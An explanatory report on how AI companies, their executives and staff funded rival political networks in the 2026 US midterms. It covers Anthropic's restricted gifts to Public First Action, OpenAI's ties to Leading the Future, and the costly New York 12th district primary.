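Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in November 2025, three months after Leading the Future began. According to its website, Public First Action aims to educate Americans about AI and promote safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* quoted Carson on a more political aim, the "need to check the unmatched election spending of those opposed to AI safeguards".

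The nonprofit works alongside three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The third, Public First, collects donations and passes most of them to the other two. It had spent nothing directly on candidates by 2 December 2026, according to Transformer.

Before any money arrived, the network hoped to raise $50 million. Carson told the New York Times in February 2026 that his group had raised nearly that much, and in April he told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million. On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million in total, including $20 million in the previous ten days. None of the new money came from Anthropic, according to a person quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80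 million*.

Outsiders cannot check these totals. If they are right, and the February figure already included Anthropic's $20 million, other donors had given nearly $30 million by February and about $60 million by the end of June.

### The restriction on the February donation

In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". The spokesperson said the gift was only for educating the public about AI policy and promoting safe AI. Reuters had wrongly reported in February that the money would back candidates, and most other outlets had assumed the same.

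Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction before. Anthropic had written in February that it was giving to a 501(c)(4) that would support public education. That statement was consistent with a restriction but did not mention one.

Transformer argued that the ambiguity probably helped Public First Action. The group looked like a serious opponent for Leading the Future because a very rich AI company seemed to be paying for its campaigns. Other donors might have been more willing to give, and politicians more willing to support regulation, if they expected many more millions to follow. This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence that Anthropic or the group planned it.

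Some coverage changed after the disclosure. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), about a second donation in July, described Public First Action as "a lobbying organization". Other accounts repeated the original assumption. In late September the Campaign Legal Center still listed Anthropic among AI donors who together had given more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates".

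### The ban on political money from federal contractors

Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether its donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. In July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

The ban dates from 1940, when Congress feared that companies would use their profits from government contracts to buy political favour. According to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Federal government contractors (2024)*, a contractor may not give money to a federal candidate, a party or a political committee, including a super PAC. It also may not pay for its own independent expenditures in federal races. The ban starts when the government asks for bids or negotiations begin, whichever comes first, and usually lasts until the work is finished.

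Contractors cannot avoid the ban by giving through a nonprofit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 115.2 Prohibition* forbids them to contribute "directly or indirectly", and it also covers money given "to any person for any political purpose or use". Anthropic therefore could not lawfully have made the donation that much of the press described in February, at least where federal candidates were concerned.

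However, the ban doesn't apply to state or local elections, and a contractor's executives, employees and shareholders may give unlimited amounts of their own money to super PACs. A contractor may also set up a corporate PAC, a committee that gives employees' money to candidates. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. The committee, AnthroPAC, can give up to $5,000 per candidate.

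Enforcement is also weak. Before the donation, the Washington Examiner pointed out that Anthropic could give to Carson's nonprofit, which could then pass the money to a super PAC without naming the company. Carson would not promise to refuse Anthropic's money. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told the newspaper that earmarking money for a super PAC in this way would be illegal, but that the commission tended to ignore indirect violations. Even when a contractor called the Hamilton Company gave $300,000 directly to a super PAC in the 2020 cycle, the commission fined it only $56,000.

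In *The Politics of AI*, Bauer (2026), a former White House counsel, called the ban on contributions by federal contractors a prohibition "largely in name only", partly because corporations already cannot give to federal candidates or parties. This understates the ban's effect on super PACs, which may take unlimited money from an ordinary company but none from a contractor. Bauer also counts OpenAI and Google as contractors, so OpenAI could not lawfully have given company money to Leading the Future.

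Although Perplexity is also a government contractor, it gave money to Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that the $100,000 donation came from a technically separate company, Perplex AI.

### The wider restriction announced in July

Anthropic's April statement mentioned only federal elections. On 21 July Anthropic announced the second $20 million, which brought its total to $40 million, and wrote that neither donation could go towards helping or hurting any candidate for federal, state or local office.

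The difference matters because the network also works in state politics. The contractor ban does not cover Marsha Blackburn's race for governor of Tennessee, so under the April wording, but not the July wording, Anthropic's money could have paid for the February advertisements supporting her.

Anthropic may have widened the restriction on the first donation after April. More likely, the restriction was always this broad, and the spokesperson mentioned federal elections because Transformer had asked about a federal law. The April statement also said the gift was "exclusively" for education and policy. Anthropic's announcements don't include the terms of either gift, so outsiders can't confirm either explanation.

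A Public First Action spokesman said in a CNBC article, reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that the first $20 million was for educating the public about AI policy and not for political purposes.

The money could still pay for polls, public events, lobbying and advertisements about an issue. Anthropic clearly hoped this work would reach candidates, because its July post called on "policymakers and candidates" to propose measures against AI's risks. A group can often use the same advertisement to persuade candidates to adopt a policy and to help them get elected, though these are different goals.

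### How restricted money can make room for election spending

Federal tax law also bars Public First Action from making election work its primary activity, whoever its donors are. The IRS may tax its political spending.

The IRS has not set a clear percentage for "primary". Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014) reports that notes for IRS instructors gave 51 percent as the usual meaning. This led to the common reading that election work must stay under half of a group's spending. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* associates a 49 percent share with groups that take "an aggressive posture". Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* adds that it is unclear how to measure campaign activity. A cautious group would stay well below half.

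Anthropic's gift could raise this limit. Suppose that the under-half reading is correct and that a nonprofit with $30 million in unrestricted donations spends everything it has within one tax year. It can spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company gives it another $20 million for education only, its total spending rises to $50 million and the limit on election work rises to just under $25 million. The group can take all of that from the original $30 million, then spend the rest and the company's $20 million on education.

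| Hypothetical case | Unrestricted money | Money for education only | Most it can spend on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restricted gift | $30 million | None | Just under $15 million |
| One restricted gift | $30 million | $20 million | Just under $25 million |
| Two restricted gifts | $30 million | $40 million | $30 million |

Each restricted dollar therefore raises the limit by 50 cents, even though none of it goes to a campaign. The higher limit stops helping once it exceeds the money the group can use for election work. With $40 million of restricted money, the tax rule would allow almost $35 million of election work, but the group would have only $30 million to spend on it.

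Public First Action may not have needed this help. If other donors really had given about $60 million by the end of June, that money alone could have supported nearly $30 million of election work, more than all the network's super PACs spent in the primaries. But the tax test depends on what a group spends, not what it has in the bank. Public First Action had put many millions into elections, so it had to spend at least as much on other work, which was all that Anthropic's $40 million could pay for.

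### The Gottheimer advertisement

All of this depends on telling education apart from campaigning, which can be hard. In February 2026, for example, Public First Action ran a 30-second advertisement in New Jersey about Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI. According to Transformer, it said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Quartz quoted another line: "He can make sure A.I. serves us, not the other way around".

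The advertisement asked viewers to contact Gottheimer about a bill that would stop states from making rules against AI scams, which is the sort of request an issue group makes. It did not ask anyone to vote for him, and it appeared more than three months before New Jersey's June primary.

The IRS can also count a communication as political activity when it doesn't ask people to vote for or against a candidate. In *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), the IRS refused 501(c)(4) status to a group that said political activity made up less than a third of its spending. The IRS put the share at about 60 percent. Many of the group's communications identified candidates, discussed issues on which they differed, and appeared close to an election, but had no connection to scheduled legislative action.

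By those standards, the Gottheimer advertisement was probably acceptable because of its date and its request about a bill. But praising a sitting congressman in an election year was still likely to help him. Quartz called the advertisement an endorsement and Anthropic's "seal of approval" on Gottheimer, although Public First Action had paid for it. Leading the Future also attacked it as though it were an endorsement.

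The public record doesn't show which donor's money Public First Action used. Anthropic's restriction might have allowed the company's money to pay for an advertisement like this one if "influence" has a narrow legal meaning rather than its everyday one, because a narrower meaning would rule out less political spending.

### Who paid for the super PACs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could make a donation that the company could not. On 4 May 2026 he gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

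Five other Anthropic employees gave the same committee a total of more than $2 million. The largest gifts were $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, $500,000 from Shauna Kravec and $400,000 from Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee, gave $5,000 to the network, which was supposedly opposed to his employer.

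According to Transformer, the Public First super PAC had raised $4.91 million by the end of September. Amodei and his employees gave almost two-thirds of it. They gave as individuals, but they own or work for Anthropic, whose preferred policies the network supports, so it would be misleading to say that the company had no part in the election spending.

Most of the money for the other two super PACs came from Public First Action. It had given at least $5.5 million to the network's super PACs by the end of March, and it gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more in the following three months, according to Axios. If Anthropic's restriction held, other donors supplied all of this. The group claims those donors gave $60 million, which would easily cover it, but their names are secret. The filings also don't show whether Amodei or other people at Anthropic gave privately to the nonprofit.

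Transformer found it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies hid its own donors. In April Public First Action was the only one of the main AI nonprofits sending money to super PACs. Leading the Future's super PACs named the donors behind their election money. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Many political groups do use it, but the secrecy is a particular problem here because, without a list of donors, outsiders cannot verify that Anthropic's money stayed out of elections.

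The network was even more secretive in Colorado. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed that Public First Action had given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The super PAC spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Democratic House primary and $1 million attacking his opponent, Shannon Bird. Its online ads seem to have focused on issues such as immigration and prescription drug costs, not AI.

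Rutinel won on 30 June, before Latino Victory Fund had to report where the money came from. Public First's spokesman confirmed the gift but said Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements. The arrangement was legal, though it left Colorado voters unaware that an AI policy group was paying to influence them.

### Whether the network was a "paper tiger"

Transformer concluded in April that without Anthropic's money the network might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". By then the network's super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million, while Leading the Future and its affiliates had disclosed more than $50 million in donations.

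The prediction was wrong about the primaries, because donors whom Transformer could not see in April made up for the money that Anthropic could not provide. Citation Needed counts $23.3 million of independent expenditures by the network's super PACs, nearly seven times the April figure. CNBC reported that Public First Action had spent $20 million by the end of June, close to the $24 million that Leading the Future had spent on primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two networks' combined spending on the primaries at $50.7 million.

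Transformer was more accurate about reserves. At the end of June, the network's three super PACs had about $2 million left combined, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future. If its fundraising claims were accurate, Public First Action could give them more, but only from other donors' money and within the tax limit. Leading the Future's main super PAC has no such limit because it exists to influence elections.

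There is also an argument that the smaller side did not need to match its opponent's spending. The blogger danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first money spent in a primary introduces a candidate to voters, while later money has to persuade people who already know the candidate. A group with less to spend should therefore get more from each dollar. The argument is reasonable for a group that spreads its money across many races, but the network put more than half of its $23.3 million into a single New York primary, supporting Alex Bores. By the last of those millions, extra advertising was presumably doing little good.

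## How closely OpenAI was tied to Leading the Future

On 12 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced its donation, Chris Lehane wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that the company would not make similar donations. He told CNN that OpenAI gave nothing to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. Employees could still support whomever they liked.

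The reason makes sense, since donors to an outside group usually have to accept its choice of candidates and advertisements. But if Bauer is right that OpenAI is a federal contractor, the law already barred it from giving to super PACs. It could still have made a restricted gift to a nonprofit, as Anthropic did, so the memo ruled out a legal option.

In a fuller public statement on 1 June, OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that it would be open about any change. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group "or have visibility into their operations". It added: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

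Unlike the February memo, the June statement did not mention 501(c)(4)s, so it did not rule out a gift to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. An OpenAI spokesperson soon told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI.

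### What OpenAI has paid for

No OpenAI gift to the network has become public since. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) listed Leading the Future's main donors in late October, and OpenAI was not among them.

The Campaign Legal Center nevertheless lists OpenAI among the donors to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups. If that means OpenAI gave to Leading the Future, it contradicts both organisations' denials. The centre may have treated Brockman's money as the company's, or counted money OpenAI spent on a proposed ballot measure in California.

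The ballot measure began with a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. After Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, OpenAI and Common Sense Media filed competing ballot initiatives, then merged them on 9 January 2026. The joint version would have made companies use technology to check users' ages and banned advertising aimed at children (Common Sense Media, 2026). Independent auditors would also have reported to the state attorney general on risks to children, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

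According to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, OpenAI pledged $10 million to the committee of that name and was its only funder as of April 2026. The pledge is an exception to Lehane's statement that OpenAI did not contribute to political action committees, though it fits the reason he gave, because a sole funder keeps control. It also means that OpenAI's June denial of donations to "political candidates or campaigns" is accurate only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns.

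OpenAI also lobbies in its own name. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, reports that the company's federal lobbying rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025. OpenAI spent a record $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026.

### Lehane's part in the founding

The evidence of a link between OpenAI and the super PAC varies considerably in quality. Some is documented, meaning the people involved admit it or a written record shows it. Some is reported only by journalists or campaigners, and the organisations concerned dispute some.

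OpenAI admits that Lehane advised on the creation of Leading the Future. A spokesperson told Transformer that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but "has no current involvement".

The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies, according to a passage quoted by Obsolete, a publication critical of OpenAI. Wired reported that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. According to Transformer, he was part of a group that advised on the whole network, including Build American AI. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way" and had given Leading the Future no feedback since its launch.

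Campaigners make the stronger, disputed claim that Lehane created Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the super PAC his "brainchild". The Revolving Door Project wrote that setting it up was one of his first acts at OpenAI. That doesn't fit the timing well, because by the Revolving Door Project's own account 2025 was his first full year there, and the super PAC didn't launch until that August. Neither group offers evidence that he did more than the journalists reported.

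Even the modest account of OpenAI's role is hard to reconcile with the company's denials. In May a spokesperson said the company had given the network no funding "or any support", and in June another said it had not "been involved with" Build American AI. Advice from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer on how to set up the network would ordinarily count as both support and involvement.

OpenAI may regard Lehane's advice as private. Its June statement says employees may advise political organisations in their personal capacities, which would cover him without naming him. The distinction between personal and company activity is harder to accept for Lehane than for Brockman, who spent his own money, because Lehane was advising on the politics of AI, which is his job at OpenAI.

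### The choice of Josh Vlasto

Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto as one of Leading the Future's two leaders. This is weak evidence because it rests on what unnamed people think. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied the claim when asked, but organisations often decline to answer questions about hiring, so the lack of a denial adds little.

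Lehane and Vlasto's history makes the claim plausible. Lehane worked at the crypto exchange Coinbase before joining OpenAI and still sits on the exchange's board. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, says that Lehane "effectively created" the crypto super PAC Fairshake and worked closely with Vlasto there (Obsolete). But Andreessen Horowitz, as a major donor to Fairshake, would have known Vlasto too, so the Fairshake connection explains why he got the job but doesn't show who chose him.

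### The Build American AI messages

On 3 May 2026 Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter that four separate entities funded him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When the reporter later asked how the network's leaders divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded his group.

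Leamer's messages are documented, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both dispute what he wrote in them. Hunt also said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone, not the funders, made all decisions about candidates, policy and operations.

Leamer was in a good position to know who paid for his work, and he had no obvious reason to invent a funder. But his second message suggests that, if the money reached him through Leading the Future, he may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. That is probably what happened, since a leaked record could expose a false denial from either organisation. Outsiders can't settle the question without Build American AI's list of donors.

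Even the innocent explanation does little to help OpenAI, because it would mean that a senior figure in the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's a month before the company told the public that the two were separate.

Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer argued that a donation in a "personal capacity" lets a company "have it both ways", because it can disown the gift or take credit for it as convenient (Obsolete quotes both). Kasten's remark is one person's impression, but if he is right, OpenAI could gain influence from the super PAC without giving it money or instructions. A politician who believes that OpenAI is behind the group may treat the company more carefully, whether or not the belief is true.

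### Objections from OpenAI's staff

Some of the strongest objections came from inside OpenAI. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Employees had also complained about OpenAI's own policy work, including its support for the Illinois liability shield.

The June statement came out shortly afterwards, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed it for employees that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show it to congressional aides, which suggests that Kasten was right about the confusion in Washington.

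Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times made the message public on 30 September, according to Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*.

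Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple, and told the Times in February that it would arrive by the end of March. The Brockmans' full pledge and the $50 million that eventually came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders would have totaled $100 million, so those two commitments probably account for nearly all of the "more than $100 million" the group announced at its launch.

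Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC opposed to Leading the Future, said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused Brockman's reversal. His message supports this, since it mentioned his concern about the effect on colleagues. But the payment was already late by the time of the May meeting. The pressure may have turned a delay into a refusal, or he may have had doubts before then. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

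Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a group on the other side, Guardrails Alliance, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Tech workers and unions had launched the group in June with $5 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. That figure must have included pledges, because the group reported receipts of only about $742,000 by the end of June.

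One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each.

The dissent went beyond one large cheque. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to three congressional candidates who favoured AI safeguards: Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Cerón Uribe gave $28,000 of this, and others gave the remaining $190,000 or so. Pho and Waldron (2026) noted in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that this put the donors on the same side as their employer's main competitor.

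These sums are far smaller than the Brockmans' $25 million and could not change the balance between the networks. But they show that Brockman's political views were not those of OpenAI as a whole, and that many of his colleagues did not regard his donation as a purely private matter.

### OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz move apart

In 2025 OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted much the same laws, so it mattered little which one Leading the Future resembled more. The difference mattered by mid-2026 because OpenAI was supporting state laws that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed.

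OpenAI and the venture capital firm have different interests, even though the firm owns a stake in OpenAI. The firm invests in many young companies, so it has reason to resist almost any rule that might later apply to them. OpenAI already does much of what the state laws require, and it needs to keep researchers who want regulation.

Transformer observed that Leading the Future's network softened its position on state laws soon after OpenAI did. The timing is consistent with OpenAI influencing the network, but also with the network trying to keep Brockman as a donor or noticing which laws were going to pass anyway.

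Build American AI's position on the Illinois bill makes direct control by OpenAI unlikely. When the group backed the bill on 28 May, it criticised the requirement for outside audits, warning that they might become "politicized or ineffective" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*). OpenAI had given the audits as a reason to support the bill, so a group taking its instructions would probably not have objected to them.

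The network changed its statements much more than its choice of candidates. In October, a month after OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, Rozen reported that Leading the Future was spending millions to elect candidates who opposed restrictions on AI. These candidates included Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, who wanted federal law to block state AI rules. Two other Republicans it supported, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, promised to oppose "heavy-handed" regulation.

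Critics see this as a division of labour in which OpenAI publicly asks for regulation while its president's super PAC helps elect people who will prevent it. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. That suspicion was reasonable in 2025, when OpenAI and the super PAC wanted much the same thing. It is less convincing for late 2026, because by then Brockman had withheld half of his pledge and OpenAI had publicly disowned the group. But Brockman never announced that he was withholding the money, and neither he nor OpenAI publicly asked Leading the Future to change which candidates it backed.

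### What "OpenAI-backed" can accurately mean

News outlets used OpenAI's name loosely throughout the campaign. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs "backed by OpenAI and a16z" (Andreessen Horowitz). Most readers would take that to mean that OpenAI had given money, but no public record shows that it did.

In February the New York Times described Leading the Future as "backed by OpenAI's leaders", which is closer to the truth but makes the support sound wider than it was. Brockman was the only OpenAI executive known to have given the group a large sum. Altman's biggest political gifts in 2025 were $7,000 to a fundraising committee for the Democratic senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party, according to Gizmodo.

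Fortune (2025) described the super PAC more accurately from the start, as "backed by OpenAI President Greg Brockman" and Andreessen Horowitz. Sledge was similarly careful in October 2026, writing that "the president of OpenAI and its investors" had bankrolled it. That wording needs qualifying, because Andreessen Horowitz has many other investments and by then disagreed with OpenAI about state laws.

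Calling Leading the Future "OpenAI-backed" is therefore defensible only if it means that people at OpenAI supported it. OpenAI's president and his wife provided a third of the disclosed money, and its head of global affairs advised on the launch. The label was most accurate in the autumn of 2025, when the Brockmans had given as much as Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted similar laws. A year later, the couple had stopped giving and OpenAI was asking Congress for rules that many of the super PAC's candidates opposed.

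## The New York primary in which both networks spent

The two networks' biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers central Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. The district is one of the richest in the country and so reliably Democratic that whoever wins the primary effectively wins the seat. Jerry Nadler, the sitting congressman, was retiring.

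Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator from the East Side, entered the race in October 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. He had worked as a data scientist at Palantir, and says he quit after the company signed a deal to help the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, a state legislator from the West Side and a former aide to Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump, also ran.

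### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Leading the Future opposed the RAISE Act as Bores first proposed it and called his views extreme, according to *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The network accepted the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed but kept campaigning against Bores. He said "AI megadonors" had pledged $10 million to stop him because his law frightened them.

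Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that this was a lot to spend on one seat, since a new member of the House has little power over legislation. She suggested that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, agreed, telling Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target them if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input.

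The choice of district supports this explanation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so beating Bores would probably replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. The campaign made little sense as a way to change votes in Congress, but it could work as a warning.

### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future began attacking Bores in 2025 through its Democratic arm, Think Big. An early advertisement claimed that AI laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

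Another advertisement had little to do with AI regulation. It criticised Bores for working at Palantir while the company had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and suggested he was a hypocrite for now wanting to abolish the agency, according to The Verge (2026). It came out when ICE raids and a killing by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future explained the choice in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026): "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue." Fairshake had used the same tactic for the crypto industry.

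Bores sent the group a cease-and-desist letter alleging that it had made false statements about his work. He also called it "ironic" that a Palantir billionaire was attacking him for having worked at Palantir. He presumably meant Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers.

Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists more than $4 million of spending between 12 and 18 June by Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's Democratic arm, which supported Bores. About two-thirds went on digital advertising, and the rest paid for television and newspaper advertisements, digital billboards and a $3,330 truck billboard. Several entries are for identical amounts, so the list may include duplicates.

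Some of the online support for Bores was less open. Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in his favour, and evidence suggested a link to You Can Push Back, a super PAC created by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. The super PAC declined to comment, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*.

Bores's opponents used this support against him. At a debate in early June, Lasher said voters weren't hearing about the money Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending to elect Bores (Fortune (2026)). At another point, Schlossberg told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was between ideologies, not companies.

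His campaign also said that it had never planned to make AI safety its central subject and that the super PACs had forced the label on him. That is only partly convincing, because he ran on his record of regulating AI in New York and promised to do the same in Congress. But the super PACs spent far more than his campaign, so they had more influence over what voters heard about him.

### How the spending grew

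Leading the Future spent far more at first. A week after Anthropic announced its donation, Bloomberg Government reported that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, while Jobs and Democracy was only starting to support him, with $450,000. The gap was still wide in March, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, but by early June Bores's supporters had spent more than his opponents.

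| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| March | $1.95 million | $602,208 |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus a $3.5 million pledge from Larsen |
| 23 June, the day of the primary | $8.15 million | $19.4 million |

The early June figures come from Transformer's tracker. Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.01 million by then. It spent about $13 million in total, more than three-quarters of it in the last few weeks of the race, when many voters had probably already formed an opinion of Bores.

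News outlets published several totals for the race, mostly because they counted different groups. Sledge put the two main networks' spending at $21.3 million. Subtracting Think Big's $8.15 million leaves about $13.15 million for Jobs and Democracy, which matches the "roughly $13 million" in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

The $27 million figure also includes spending by Larsen's You Can Push Back and by Dream NYC, two other super PACs that supported Bores. Dream NYC began with a very large donation from a single Anthropic employee. Nguyen gave a more exact total of $27.83 million, about $280,000 more than the sum of her figures for each side. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by unions and tech workers, reported spending almost exactly that amount on Bores.

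| Group | Position | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First network) | For Bores | $13.15 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $2 million to $3 million, inferred from the other totals |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $285,000 |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.15 million |

WYSU reported a higher total of more than $29 million in mid-July, perhaps because it included late-reported spending or organisations that Transformer did not count.

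These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher. They also exclude about $2 million that Nuestro PAC spent against Lasher, according to federal data collected on the page *Micah Charles Lasher*. With both included, outside groups spent about $22 million supporting Bores or attacking Lasher, and about $18 million supporting Lasher or attacking Bores. Outside support for the two leading candidates was therefore much more even than the AI groups' spending alone, which gave Bores more than twice as much help as his opponents.

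### The result and how each side read it

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Schlossberg received 11%, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7% and Conway 6%, according to the election-night count in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He still favoured regulation. Rogelberg reported that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres.

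Bores said the industry had set out to make people afraid to oppose it and had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". In his view, the attacks had made his campaign a rallying point for AI regulation. He said his opponents had spent more than $10 million, roughly what he said they had pledged but about $2 million more than Think Big reported.

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Vlasto, asked about the result, said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that favours AI safeguards, took this response as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat. Leading the Future may also have been reluctant to claim victory when the winner agreed with Bores about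 AI.

Brad Carson, co-founder of the Public First network, had prepared for a defeat. A week before the primary, he told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." He was right about the policy, but his network had still spent $13 million to choose between two candidates it liked. Kovacevich said it did so because it wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. The network also needed to show other politicians that it would defend them if Leading the Future attacked, and it at least achieved that.

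### What one race can show about the money

City & State named OpenAI among the winners on election night, and NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. Leading the Future got the result it had spent money to achieve, but this doesn't show that its advertisements caused it.

Lasher had other large advantages. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all endorsed him, and Bloomberg's super PAC spent more promoting him than Think Big spent attacking Bores. He also had stronger local support. As of February, 68% of the money he had raised came from Manhattan, compared with 16% of Bores's, according to City & State (2026). An Emerson College poll in May showed the two men almost level.

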